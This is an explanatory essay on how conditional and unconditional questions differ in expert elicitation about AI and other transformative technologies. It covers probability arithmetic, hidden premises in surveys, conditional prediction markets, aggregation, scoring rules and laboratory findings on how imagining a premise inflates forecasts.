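# Conditional and Unconditional Questions in Expert Elicitation about Transformative Technologies

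## What conditional and unconditional questions ask

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting probabilities or numerical estimates from people who know a subject well. Researchers use it when someone has to make a decision before the data are available, as with sea-level rise or the arrival of machines that can do most human work. M. Granger Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, defines it as seeking "carefully reasoned judgments from experts about an uncertain quantity or process". Experts often give these judgments as a subjective probability distribution, which assigns probabilities to the possible answers according to what the expert believes. Morgan warns that elicitation is not a cheap replacement for research.

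The people who run such studies can ask how likely an outcome is, all things considered, or how likely it is if something else holds. For example:

- How likely is it that AI causes a global catastrophe by 2100?
- Suppose that human-level AI exists by 2040. How likely is it then that AI causes a global catastrophe by 2100?

To answer the unconditional question, an expert has to consider whether and when human-level AI will arrive, and what will happen if it doesn't. To answer the conditional question, the expert assumes that it arrives and judges only the consequences. Similarly, an oceanographer can forecast sea level in 2100 outright or for a planet that has warmed by 3 °C. The same person can give very different answers to the two questions without changing their mind, and a reader who sees only a number cannot tell which question it answers.

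### How the probabilities fit together

A premise is a hypothetical that the respondent has to take as true. The conditional probability of an outcome is its probability on that supposition, written P(outcome | premise), where the bar means "given". The unconditional probability, P(outcome), weighs every way the future might go. The joint probability, P(premise and outcome), is the chance that both come about. As Easwaran, in *Conditional Probabilities*, sets out, the three are related by a simple ratio wherever the premise has some chance of being true:

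P(outcome | premise) = P(premise and outcome) ÷ P(premise)

From this follows the law of total probability, by which an unconditional probability is the average of the conditional ones, weighted by how likely each premise is:

P(outcome) = P(premise) × P(outcome | premise) + P(not premise) × P(outcome | not premise)

Take an expert who gives human-level AI a 50% chance of existing by 2040. If it does, she puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10%. If it does not, she puts it at 1%, which is above zero because weaker systems could also do harm, and because "not by 2040" includes 2041. Her all-things-considered forecast is then 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1% = 5.5%. The sum is easier to see as a count of 1,000 possible futures:

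| | AI catastrophe by 2100 | No AI catastrophe by 2100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI by 2040 | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| No human-level AI by 2040 | 5 | 495 | 500 |
| Total | 55 | 945 | 1,000 |

This expert could truthfully report 10%, 5% or 5.5%. Someone who wants to know how dangerous human-level AI would be if it arrived by 2040 needs the 10% (50 futures out of 500). The 5% (50 out of 1,000) is the joint probability that human-level AI arrives by 2040 and a catastrophe happens. Someone who wants the total risk from AI this century needs the 5.5% (55 out of 1,000). The 5% and the 5.5% are close only because she puts the risk without early human-level AI at 1%. If she put it at 8%, the joint probability would still be 5%, but the total would be 9%.

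New evidence can also change her unconditional forecast without changing her conditional one. If a technical breakthrough persuades her that human-level AI by 2040 is 90% likely, her unconditional forecast rises to 9.1%, while her conditional forecast can stay at 10%. A reader who knows only the conditional forecast can infer almost nothing about the unconditional one. If the reader also knows that she gives the premise a 50% probability, the unconditional forecast must lie between 5% and 55%. Calculating it exactly also requires her forecast for the case where the premise fails.

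Since the total is an average of the two conditional forecasts, it must lie between them. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, illustrate this with a person who puts AI-caused existential catastrophe at 25% but would lower that estimate to 6.2% if a particular event, itself 20% likely, happened. If the event doesn't happen, the estimate must rise to 29.7% (0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%). People often break this rule without noticing. Molly Hickman (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, describes an expert who starts with a casual 10%, then considers whether a related event happens or not, and finds that combining the forecasts for both outcomes gives 13%. Hickman treats the mismatch as a sign that the related event matters to the expert's view.

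The law extends to any list of premises of which exactly one must come true, called a partition. For example, warming of under 2 °C, 2 to 3 °C, and more than 3 °C form a partition. A few scenarios chosen to be instructive usually don't form a partition, so no average of the answers will produce an unconditional forecast.

### Where a premise can sit

The premise in the example above was easy to see. A premise can also appear in the instructions, in a definition or in the list of permitted answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, has premises in all of these places.

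One survey question explicitly asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. They then judged its long-run effect on humanity, and the median respondent gave a 5% probability to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. A researcher who thinks HLMI is very unlikely could sincerely give the same answer as one who expects it next year.

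Respondents were asked to forecast the date of HLMI assuming that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Under that assumption, the combined forecast reached 50% by 2047. The forecast therefore leaves out wars and collapses that would stop research, and respondents had to decide whether a treaty halting AI development counts as a disruption. Including such disruptions would lower the forecast by an amount that depends on the respondent. For example, a respondent who gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 under the assumption, and sees a 10% chance of a disruption bad enough to rule it out by then, has an unconditional forecast of 45%.

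The definition of HLMI contained another premise, "Think feasibility, not adoption". For narrower tasks, Grace and colleagues explained "feasible" as meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do the task within a year if it chose to, and they told respondents to ignore whether it would choose to. The word "feasible" therefore contains a condition. A respondent who expects robot surgeons to be possible in 2040 but illegal until 2070 should answer 2040.

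Readers can easily overlook a premise in a definition. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, discuss the same survey's question about full automation of labour. That question covers every occupation, whereas the HLMI question covers every task. They describe it as one that "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", although its definition included the same words about feasibility as the HLMI definition. Grace and colleagues think some of their respondents may have misread it in the same way.

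A condition is hardest to notice when it comes from the list of answers. The forecasting platform Metaculus makes forecasters' probabilities on a multiple-choice question sum to 100%, because it intends the format for topics where exactly one option will occur. This is harmless when the options cover every outcome. But suppose a question about who will build HLMI first lists three companies and has no option for "none of them". A forecaster who privately gives the companies 30%, 20% and 10%, and leaves 40% for none of them, has to scale the three figures up to about 50%, 33% and 17%. These are her probabilities conditional on one of the three succeeding, so she has answered a conditional question even though the condition was never stated.

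### Why researchers ask each kind

Conditional questions can be used to find where people disagree. Two forecasters who give an outcome different overall probabilities may disagree about how likely the premise is, how likely the outcome is if the premise holds, or both. Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 22 people with opposed views of AI risk. The sceptics were mostly superforecasters, people with a record of highly accurate forecasts in tournaments, and their median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12%. The concerned group, all specialists, gave 20%. Yet the groups almost agreed on the chance of powerful AI by 2100, at 90% and 88%.

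If a catastrophe requires powerful AI, dividing each group's probability of catastrophe by its probability of powerful AI gives implied conditional forecasts of roughly 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group. Nearly all of the gap therefore concerns what happens once such AI is possible. The division is crude because it uses group medians, and the groups probably disagree somewhat about timing despite agreeing about 2100. The concerned group's median estimate of when AI will displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

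Identical unconditional answers can also conceal disagreement about how two events are related. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* describes two forecasters who give the same forecasts for Bing's market share and Alphabet's market value but have quite different ideas of how the two are connected. Similarly, a colleague of the expert in the table might share her 50% for human-level AI by 2040 and her 5.5% for catastrophe, but think catastrophe equally likely whether or not human-level AI comes by 2040.

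People choosing between policies have a more practical need. Sarma and colleagues point out that a bare 20% forecast tells a decision-maker little about whether any course of action would change it, and they recommend asking how AI timelines shift under different investment or diplomatic scenarios. Other fields have done this for a long time. Central banks routinely report forecasts that assume a set path for their policy instruments, as the Cleveland Fed working paper *Evaluating Conditional Forecasts from Vector Autoregressions* notes. Sanderson, Scherbov and colleagues (2004), in *Conditional Probabilistic Population Forecasting*, argue that demographers can answer policy-makers' "what if" questions and still report probabilities. (Whether the difference between two such forecasts measures the effect of the policy is a separate and harder matter.)

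A conditional question also spares experts from judging things they know nothing about. The philosopher Alan Hájek observes in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be* (2003) that someone can be confident that the ground in Moscow is wet if it is raining there, without having an opinion on whether it is raining. Similarly, a specialist in ice sheets can say what 3 °C of warming would do without predicting energy policy for the next seventy years. A minister can also judge the consequences of a policy without estimating how likely she is to choose it. Hájek quotes Dorothy Edgington, who finds it absurd that people should have to estimate how likely they are to do something before judging its consequences.

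Other outcomes are too remote to check. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 experts and skilled forecasters about the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and asked which earlier events would change their estimates. They turned the replies into 75 questions, some of which resolve as early as 2030. The extinction forecast cannot be tested for decades, but researchers can find out fairly soon whether the earlier events happened and whether forecasters then revised their views as they said they would.

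An unconditional question asks for the overall probability of an outcome, including the chance that the dangerous technology never appears. A government deciding how much to spend on AI risk compared with pandemics wants that figure, and a conditional forecast would leave it to estimate how likely the technology is to appear. An unconditional forecast can also be scored whatever happens, whereas a forecast conditional on human-level AI by 2040 cannot be scored if 2040 comes without it.

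Unconditional questions are harder to answer than conditional ones. The economist Simon Wren-Lewis, on the blog Mainly Macro (2014), explains that forecasting next year's output requires getting oil prices, foreign demand, fiscal policy and much else right, while predicting how a change in interest rates would affect output requires only knowing that relationship. Wren-Lewis therefore considers a poor record on unconditional forecasts weak evidence against a model's conditional ones. Similarly, doctors can say what tends to improve health without being able to predict how each patient will fare from year to year. Wren-Lewis's idea of a conditional forecast is stricter than the one most surveys use, since interest rates "and only interest rates" are supposed to change. A survey respondent who supposes that human-level AI exists by 2040 will usually imagine much else changing too.

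### Is any forecast free of conditions?

Some philosophers hold that no forecast is truly unconditional. Hájek argues that a probability of one half for a coin landing heads rests on tacit assumptions about the coin, the toss and the surroundings, and ultimately on everything the speaker knows. The Italian probability theorist Bruno de Finetti similarly held that every evaluation of probability depends on the information a person has at that moment and on the person's psychology. Hájek concludes that conditional probability is the basic notion, and that an unconditional probability is the special case in which the condition must be true.

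Easwaran accepts that probabilities need a background but denies that a background is generally a condition. If an urn holds three white balls and seven black ones, the chance that the second ball drawn is black is 7/10, or 7/9 given that the first was white and stays out of the urn. Both figures presuppose the urn, but only the 7/9 has a condition in the ordinary sense. Expert surveys collect personal degrees of belief, which raise a further difficulty. Two experts with the same information may reasonably reach different probabilities, so their answers must also depend on something else, such as temperament, and an expert's temperament is not a proposition one could condition on. But Easwaran agrees with Hájek where probabilities are observed frequencies, such as the rate of heart attacks in some group, and leaves the matter more open for people who think that a body of evidence permits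 only one rational answer.

Elicitation doesn't require settling this issue, because either view allows a distinction between what a respondent already accepts and what she has to suppose for the sake of the question. An unconditional forecast, in this working sense, adds no premise to what the respondent already believes. If she is certain of something, conditioning on it leaves her probabilities unchanged, so asking her for a forecast "assuming that the laws of physics hold" makes no difference. Asking for one "assuming that science continues undisrupted" can change her answer, depending on how likely she thinks a disruption is and how much it would matter. The same instruction can therefore add nothing for one respondent but be a substantial premise for another, and the survey average will blend their answers.

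## What can be inferred from a conditional answer

### Observing a premise and bringing it about

An arms-control expert might say that war between two rivals is likelier if they sign a treaty than if they don't. A reader could easily conclude that she thinks the treaty harmful. But she may believe that it would help, and that governments mostly sign such treaties when war already threatens. She might see 1,000 possible futures like this:

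| | Futures | Wars | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense relations, treaty | 400 | 60 | 15% |
| Tense relations, no treaty | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Calm relations, treaty | 100 | 3 | 3% |
| Calm relations, no treaty | 400 | 16 | 4% |

The treaty cuts the risk of war by a quarter in both tense and calm futures. Yet P(war | treaty) is 63 in 500, or 12.6%, while P(war | no treaty) is 36 in 500, or 7.2%, because four-fifths of the treaties are signed in tense futures. To estimate the effect of signing, the expert has to imagine the treaty signed in all 1,000 futures. War then breaks out in 9% of them (the average of 15% in tense futures and 3% in calm ones), compared with 12% if nobody ever signs. Statisticians write the 9% as P(war | do(treaty)), where "do" marks an event that someone brings about from outside.

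An insurer who learns from the news that the rivals have signed should use the 12.6% figure, because the signing is also evidence of tension. A foreign minister deciding whether to sign should compare 9% with 12%, or 15% with 20% if she already knows that relations are tense. A respondent can't tell from the words "if the rivals sign a treaty" which kind of figure to give.

Medical statistics have the same problem. The blogger Dynomight points out in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that people with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. But people with high levels are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, and randomised trials suggest that taking vitamin D lowers the risk of death only a little.

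### Can conditional markets guide decisions?

The argument over whether conditional forecasts can guide policy has mostly concerned conditional prediction markets, in which people bet on an outcome and get their money back if the premise fails. The price serves as the group's conditional forecast. Traders can also derive such a forecast from the prices of ordinary contracts. *Conditional Markets*, by the economist Robin Hanson, illustrates this with troop movements. If a contract that pays $1 when the US moves troops costs 20 cents, and one that pays $1 when it moves troops and war follows costs 6 cents, the implied probability of war given the move is 30%. A decision market adds a rule for choosing an action from such prices. Under futarchy, Hanson's proposal for governing this way, voters would choose the goals and betting markets would be used to choose the policies.

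Dynomight objects that the prices show what tends to accompany a decision, which may differ from what the decision causes. Suppose Tesla's board is considering firing Elon Musk, and traders expect any successor to be slightly better. They might still bet on a lower share price if Musk goes, because a firing would suggest that the chair has come to hate Musk and may damage the company in other ways. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post by the blogger Anders_H, makes the same point with an American election. Whether Kim Jong-Un still rules North Korea affects both who wins and whether the US suffers a nuclear attack, so the market links the winner to the attack even though neither candidate would cause it.

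In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson replies that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision rests on information not reflected in the prices. He therefore recommends that decision makers trade in the market themselves, or tie the decision to the prices over a short period announced in advance. He also suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals that would otherwise pass. This should give sound estimates of what happens without a proposal, but estimates of what happens with it could still be biased.

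Dynomight doubts that tying the decision to prices is enough. In one example, traders bet on whether each of two coins will land heads. The coin with the higher price is flipped, and bets on the other are cancelled. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. Coin A is the better choice, but a trader should pay more for coin B if others may discover which kind it is before the market closes. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse and the trader will get a refund. Bolton Bailey set up this market on the betting site Manifold and arranged to reveal which kind coin B was a day before the close. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, traders soon pushed coin B's price to 90%.

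In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that basing decisions on such prices would be a mistake. He attributes this to new information coming out after traders set prices but before someone decides. When the timing of the decision is uncertain, he would run a new market just before each possible decision time, with "wait" as one of the options.

I think the two sides agree on more than their titles suggest, and Hanson's concession matters a good deal for expert surveys. A panel that answers in 2026 about a treaty in 2035 is in the position Hanson warns against, because governments will learn a great deal in between and sign or refuse accordingly. Dynomight's warning therefore applies to most surveys about transformative technologies, even if a carefully timed market could avoid the problem. One advantage of surveys over markets is that a researcher can ask what would happen if the treaty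 came about for reasons unrelated to how tense relations were. But no later event will show whether the answer was right, unless governments decide at random whether to sign.

### What a premise implies beyond its words

Respondents who take a premise as true also have to imagine how it came to be true. Dynomight gives the example of a prediction market on the chance of nuclear war if Donald Trump orders a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Traders would consider the danger of American and Russian forces fighting. They would also take the order as a sign of Trump's mood, which could lead to other risky orders.

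A date in the condition is especially informative. "Human-level AI by 2030" suggests fast progress and little regulation, whereas "human-level AI at some point" is compatible with almost any history. Suppose an expert expects human-level AI to come either from a race or from a careful build-up. She puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% after a race and 5% after a careful build-up, whatever the year. If human-level AI arrives by 2030, she thinks there is an 80% chance that a race produced it. If she knows only that it arrives at some point, she puts that chance at 30%. Her forecast of catastrophe is therefore 17% given human-level AI by 2030 and 9.5% given human-level AI at some point.

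The gap between 17% and 9.5% comes from what an early arrival reveals about the world. This expert thinks the date itself has no effect, so the gap does not measure the benefit of delay. A delay caused by a chip shortage, for example, might leave the race just as reckless.

A vaguer premise leaves respondents to fill in more themselves. Grace and colleagues gave no date for HLMI when they asked about its long-run effects, so their respondents may have imagined it arriving in different decades. Precise premises leave gaps too. For example, an ice-sheet specialist told to suppose 3 °C of warming still has to decide how quickly it happened.

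There is a limit to how much a premise can imply, and it depends on how surprising the premise is. Since a feature of the world and the premise can't both hold more often than the feature does,

P(feature | premise) ≤ P(feature) ÷ P(premise)

If a respondent considers a feature 10% likely and the premise 90% likely, her probability for the feature given the premise can be at most about 11%. It could be as high as 100% if she gives the premise only a 1% chance.

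### When the premise seems nearly impossible

A respondent who thinks human-level AI by 2030 is almost impossible has to imagine a world in which she was badly wrong, and her answer depends on how she was wrong. Suppose she gives the premise a 0.2% chance, made up of 0.1% for a secret breakthrough and 0.1% for a definition so generous that ordinary software meets it. If she puts the risk of catastrophe at 40% in the first case and 1% in the second, her conditional forecast is 20.5%. If she then changes the chances slightly, to 0.05% for the breakthrough and 0.15% for the generous definition, her conditional forecast falls to about 10.8%, while her unconditional forecast barely moves. Few people can tell 0.1% from 0.05% by introspection, so such an answer deserves much less weight than its apparent precision suggests.

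A conditional answer can be reliable even if its condition will never be met. A physician can say what a drug would do at a dose that no one will ever prescribe, because her knowledge of the drug doesn't depend on how the patient came to take it. Conditional answers are less reliable when the consequences depend on how the condition came about, as they plausibly do with advanced AI.

If the respondent gives the premise zero probability, the ratio that defines a conditional probability becomes zero divided by zero. Her conditional forecast is also multiplied by zero in the law of total probability, so a researcher can't use her other answers to check it. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, call a conditional forecast "observationally correct" if it is right for every premise that has some chance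 of occurring, and "counterfactually correct" if it is right for the premises that have none. Counterfactual correctness still makes sense if a causal model describes what the premise would do, but observations alone can't establish it.

A respondent who finds the premise unbelievable may still accept it in good faith and describe the strange world that would follow, or she may substitute a premise she can believe. Researchers can identify these respondents only by also asking how likely they think the premise is.

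### Why group summaries do not multiply

Multiplying the chance of the premise by the conditional risk gives a single expert's joint probability, but the same sum can fail badly for group averages. Here are three experts:

| | Chance of the premise | Risk if the premise holds | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 10% | 40% | 4% |
| Expert B | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Expert C | 90% | 2% | 1.8% |
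| Mean | 50% | 17.3% | 3.6% |

The mean of the experts' own products is 3.6%. Someone who saw only the first two means would multiply 50% by 17.3% and get 8.7%, which is well over twice that mean and higher than any of the three experts' own estimates. These are joint probabilities, which can be lower than the total risk. Medians give a closer result here, since multiplying them gives 5% and the median of the experts' products is 4%, but this is not guaranteed.

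The error arises because the experts who think the premise likely also think it safe. Expert A's 40% counts as much in the mean conditional risk as expert C's 2%, although A gives the premise only a 10% chance. Weighting each expert's conditional risk by the probability that expert gives the premise lowers the average from 17.3% to 7.2%, and multiplying that by the mean probability of 50% gives the correct 3.6%. If the experts who thought the premise most likely also feared it most, multiplying the unweighted means would give too low a figure.

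A report could therefore give either 17.3% or 7.2% as "the group's conditional forecast". The 7.2% figure gives most weight to expert C, as if having foreseen the premise were a reason to trust C about its consequences. That may make sense for two questions about the same machine, but someone who is good at predicting when AI will arrive could be poor at predicting what it will do.

Philosophers and statisticians know this as a general defect of averaging. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) credits Norman Dalkey with observing in 1975 that averaging experts' probabilities and then conditioning on an event can give a different result from conditioning first and then averaging. The two results match when all the experts give the event the same probability, and *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) uses this special case to characterise averaging. If A, B and C all gave the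 premise 50%, both methods in the example would produce 8.7%.

Geometric pooling avoids the mismatch. It multiplies the three experts' probabilities for each possible future, takes the cube root, and rescales the results to sum to 100%. If a catastrophe can't happen without the premise, the pooled figures for A, B and C are 47.4% for the premise, 10.3% for the conditional risk and 4.9% for both together, and the third figure is the product of the first two. However, the pooled probability of an event can depend on how the experts divide up the other possibilities. A simpler precaution is to multiply each respondent's probability for the premise by their conditional risk and then average the products, which requires the same people to answer both questions.

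### Scoring a forecast whose premise may fail

A scoring rule gives a forecaster points based on the forecast and the outcome. It is proper if forecasters can expect the best score by reporting what they believe. The Brier score, for example, is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, so a lower score is better. A forecaster might put the chance of war at 10% if the rivals sign a treaty. That forecast scores 0.01 if they sign and keep the peace, and 0.81 if they sign and fight. If they never sign, the forecast is void and gets no score.

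Suppose a panel forecasts the effects of ten possible treaties and governments sign two. The forecasts about the other eight go untested, and the two signed treaties are unlikely to be typical, since something led governments to choose them. If the panel forecasts what will happen both with and without each treaty, one forecast in each pair is sure to be scored. But no single case can test both, so the difference between them, which policy-makers most want to know, can never be tested directly.

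Voiding bets also weakens the incentive to take part. The Manifold article points out that a trader who could earn 4% in a savings account has little reason to correct a price on a distant war if there is an even chance that the bet will be refunded.

A more serious problem arises when the forecast affects which premise comes true. Boeken and colleagues use a stylised epidemic to show the advantage of conditional forecasts in this case. Policy-makers impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many Covid cases exceeds 50%, and distancing always works. Every unconditional forecast is then wrong, because a high forecast triggers distancing and leads to few cases, while a low one leads to no distancing and many cases. The conditional forecasts "many cases without distancing" and "few cases with distancing" are both correct whatever the policy-makers choose. But policy-makers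 who believe them will choose distancing, so nobody will test the forecast of many cases without it.

A forecaster whose answers influence a decision can profit by misreporting them. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company that will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever the final forecasts make likelier to turn a profit. The current forecasts are 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind, and a market pays experts for improving them. The last expert to report believes that the true figure for solar is 1/3 and agrees with the 2/5 for wind. If she says so, the company chooses wind, and she earns nothing because she did not improve the wind forecast. If she corrects the solar forecast but falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, which she believes is the worse investment, and she can expect to earn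 2/9 of a point.

Even an expert working alone may prefer actions with predictable results. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, recounts an example in which one action succeeds half the time and another only a quarter of the time. The expert can expect a better accuracy score on the second action because its result is easier to predict, and so has a reason to understate the first action's chance of success. Some experts also have a stake in the decision. Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, imagine a climate scientist with ties to construction companies who exaggerates the risk of extreme weather to encourage spending on flood barriers.

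These incentives hardly matter in an anonymous survey of thousands of researchers, where no single answer changes policy. They matter much more for a small panel advising a government on whether to license a technology.

One remedy is for the decision-maker to choose partly at random. Chen, Kash and colleagues prove in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that a decision market can make honest reporting the uniquely best strategy only if every action has some chance of being taken. Their simplest scheme divides an expert's score by the probability of the action chosen. A score on an action with a 1% chance is therefore multiplied by 100, which exactly offsets its rarity, so the expert gains nothing by influencing the choice. However, the decision-maker must be willing to take actions that look worse, and the largest possible payout grows without limit as the probability of those actions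 approaches zero.

The decision-maker can avoid randomising by asking for a recommendation and paying the expert a share of the resulting benefit. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, show that such a scheme can reward honesty about the best action and its expected value, but about nothing else to do with the outcome. A government using it would learn which policy the expert thinks is best and how good she expects the result to be, but would have no assurance that her stated probability of war was honest. It would also have to put a value on every possible outcome in advance.

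Hudson instead has two or more forecasters compete, and scores each on their accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the decision towards an action whose outcome is easy to predict, because that makes prediction easier for the rivals too. The main proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. This is a strong assumption for experts on AI risk, who disagree about most of the important questions.

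Randomising could work for a firm that makes many small decisions, but no government will decide on a nuclear treaty at random. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) builds on peer prediction, which uses other people's reports in place of a result that nobody can observe. Reciprocal scoring makes a similar substitution by rewarding forecasters for predicting another panel's answers. Both methods let researchers score forecasts about options that were not chosen, but a panel that shares a mistaken belief can still score well.

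## Laboratory experiments on supposing that a premise is true

It is natural to treat a conditional forecast as an opinion that the expert already holds and the question merely brings out. However, psychologists have found since the 1970s that supposing something for the sake of a question can change what people believe. Take again the expert who gives human-level AI a 50% chance of existing by 2040, and who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% if it does and 1% if it doesn't. Answering a conditional question could distort her forecasts in two ways:

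- Inflation: she answers 15% to the conditional question, although careful thought would have led her to 10%.
- Carry-over: she answers 10%, but after picturing a world with human-level AI she finds such a world more likely than before. If she now gives it a 70% chance, her forecast of the total risk rises from 5.5% to 7.3%.

Researchers can detect carry-over by giving the hypothetical to only some people and comparing their later answers with everyone else's. To measure inflation, they need to know the right answer to the conditional question. Nobody knows that answer for AI catastrophe, so the experiments on inflation use much more ordinary subjects.

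### Imagining an event makes it seem likelier

*Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (Koehler, 1991) reviews experiments in which people explained or imagined a possibility, and concludes that doing so makes them more confident that it is true. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes an early example from 1977, in which Ross and colleagues gave people the clinical histories of psychiatric patients and asked them to explain why a patient might later have, for example, committed suicide or contributed to the Peace Corps. People knew that the event was hypothetical, but those who had explained it thought it more likely to happen. *Inflation of Conditional Predictions* (Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork, 2006) recounts a similar result from politics, where people who imagined Gerald Ford winning the 1976 presidential election thought a Ford victory more likely than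 did people who imagined Jimmy Carter winning. A much later paper by Tešić and Hahn still describes the link between explanation and confidence as a consistent finding.

Hirt and Markman's own experiments show how large the effect can be. They gave students the files of one successful and one unsuccessful fire-fighter, including answers to a test of risk-taking. Each fire-fighter had given two risky answers and two cautious ones, so the files showed no link between risk-taking and success. Some students had to imagine that risk-takers make better fire-fighters and write down why that might be so. Others imagined and explained the reverse. The students then estimated the real correlation, from −1 to 1. The average estimate was 0.65 among those who had explained a positive link, −0.17 among those who had explained a negative one, and 0.32 in a control group that had done arithmetic instead.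 All three groups were about equally confident.

Another of their experiments looks more like a forecasting survey. In May and June 1993, Hirt and Markman recruited 115 people who considered themselves knowledgeable about baseball and gave them information on the seven teams in one division of the National League. Some of these fans then imagined that the season was over and the Montreal Expos had come first, and wrote down evidence from which someone might have predicted this. They then estimated the Expos' actual chance of winning the division at 69% on average, compared with 46% among fans who had not imagined any outcome.

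Even the control group's 46% looks too high. Those fans ranked the Philadelphia Phillies, who went on to win, about level with the Expos. If they would have given the Phillies a similar probability, only about 8% was left for the other five teams. The supposition seems to have added 23 percentage points to an estimate that was already too high.

Koehler's explanation is that people carry out these tasks by temporarily assuming that the hypothesis is true and checking how well it could account for the evidence. Doing so changes how they see the problem, what information they look for and how they weigh the evidence, in ways that favor the hypothesis over the alternatives. On this view, any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true, as a conditional survey question does, is enough to raise their confidence in it.

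The baseball fans, though, worked backwards from the supposed event to its causes. A survey respondent who supposes that human-level AI exists mostly works forwards to its consequences, and may never ask how it came about. Koehler's account predicts carry-over in both cases, but it seems reasonable to expect less of it when nobody has to explain how the premise came true. Hirt and Markman cite a study in which people who had explained a theory remained more confident in it a week later, so putting the unconditional question at the end of a questionnaire may not be enough to avoid carry-over.

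### Explaining a second outcome

Explaining a second outcome can remove the effect. Some of Hirt and Markman's baseball fans explained an Expos victory and then a victory by another team before giving their forecasts:

| What the fans explained | Average probability of an Expos win |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| Expos win | 69% |
| Expos win, then St. Louis Cardinals win | 45% |
| Expos win, then Chicago Cubs win | 51% |
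| Expos win, then a win by a team they chose | 45% |
| Expos win, then Florida Marlins win | 64% |

The Marlins were playing their first season, and the control group expected them to finish last. Explaining an outcome that hardly anyone expected barely reduced the effect of the first explanation.

The fire-fighter experiment is evidence that people don't simply average the two outcomes they have explained. If they did, students who explained a negative link and then no link would have given lower estimates than students who explained a positive link and then no link, but both groups came out close to the control group. In the baseball experiment, fans who had explained a Cardinals or Cubs victory didn't rank that team significantly higher. Instead they moved the Phillies up from about third place to second, although their instructions hadn't singled out the Phillies. Hirt and Markman conclude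 that explaining one plausible alternative prompts people to think of others.

Another experiment, about a game between two fictional football teams, suggests that memory isn't the main cause. Students who explained both a narrow and a convincing win by the same team later recalled a larger share of facts favouring that team than students who had explained nothing, but their forecasts were no more biased.

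Litchfield and Fan (2007), in *Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation*, report that a 2004 study by Hirt and colleagues replicated the finding about plausible alternatives. They also describe a 1982 experiment by Anderson that used the same fire-fighter task, in which a second explanation reduced the bias but left people with some preference for the relationship they had explained first. In their own two experiments, participants advised a burger chain whose employees were stealing food, and had no list of answers to choose from. Giving several explanations made people more willing to look for information before acting, but Litchfield and Fan also found signs that people with several good explanations felt they needed no more data.

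### Inflated answers to conditional questions

The best measurements of inflation come from word association, where researchers know the right answers. When Hebrew speakers are asked for the first word that comes to mind on hearing "chimney", 49% say "smoke" and 15% say "house". Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork showed participants such pairs and asked what percentage of people would give the second word in response to the first. They regard this as a conditional prediction, with the first word as the condition and the second as the outcome.

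In their first experiment, 30 students judged 45 pairs. On average they predicted that 49.6% of people would give the second word, but the true figure was 9.4%. Every student's average was too high, and so was the average prediction for every pair. The students weren't guessing at random, since they mostly gave higher figures to more common responses and averaged only 8.4% for pairs that nobody had produced. But they greatly overestimated once there was some connection between the words. For responses that about 4% of people gave, the average prediction was 62%.

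Each person gives only one first response to a word, so the percentages for different responses can't add up to more than 100%. Koriat and colleagues gave 20 words to two groups. One group judged the most common response to half of the words and the second most common response to the other half, and the other group did the reverse. The two predictions for a word added up to 143% on average, compared with a true total of 39.5%. When the same people judged both responses, the total was still 129%.

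Koriat and colleagues think that the outcome changes how people see the condition. Few people who hear "cheese" think of "cheddar", but someone who reads the two together notices the features of cheese that fit cheddar, and the answer then seems obvious. To test this, they used pairs in which the second word strongly suggests the first but the first rarely suggests the second. When shown the first word, only 2% of people gave the second, but students predicted that 64% would. For the same kind of pair in the opposite order, students predicted 81% and the actual figure was 60%, a much smaller error.

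If this is right, the word "catastrophe" may affect what respondents picture when they are asked, "Suppose that human-level AI exists by 2040. How likely is a catastrophe?" They may think of the kinds of human-level AI that could cause one. If they are also asked whether human-level AI would cure most diseases, they may picture a quite different system. A respondent might give a high probability to both outcomes, but would in effect have judged them under two different premises.

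Koriat and colleagues tried several ways of making people consider other responses. One group estimated how many people would *not* give the second word. Their answers implied that 56% would give it, not much lower than the 64% from people who judged it directly, when the truth was 14%. Other groups had to produce responses of their own before making predictions. These were the results for the pairs in which the second word suggests the first:

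| What the students did before predicting | Average prediction | True figure |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64% | 2% |
| Said the first word that came to mind | 47% | 2% |
| Said two words that came to mind | 44% | 2% |
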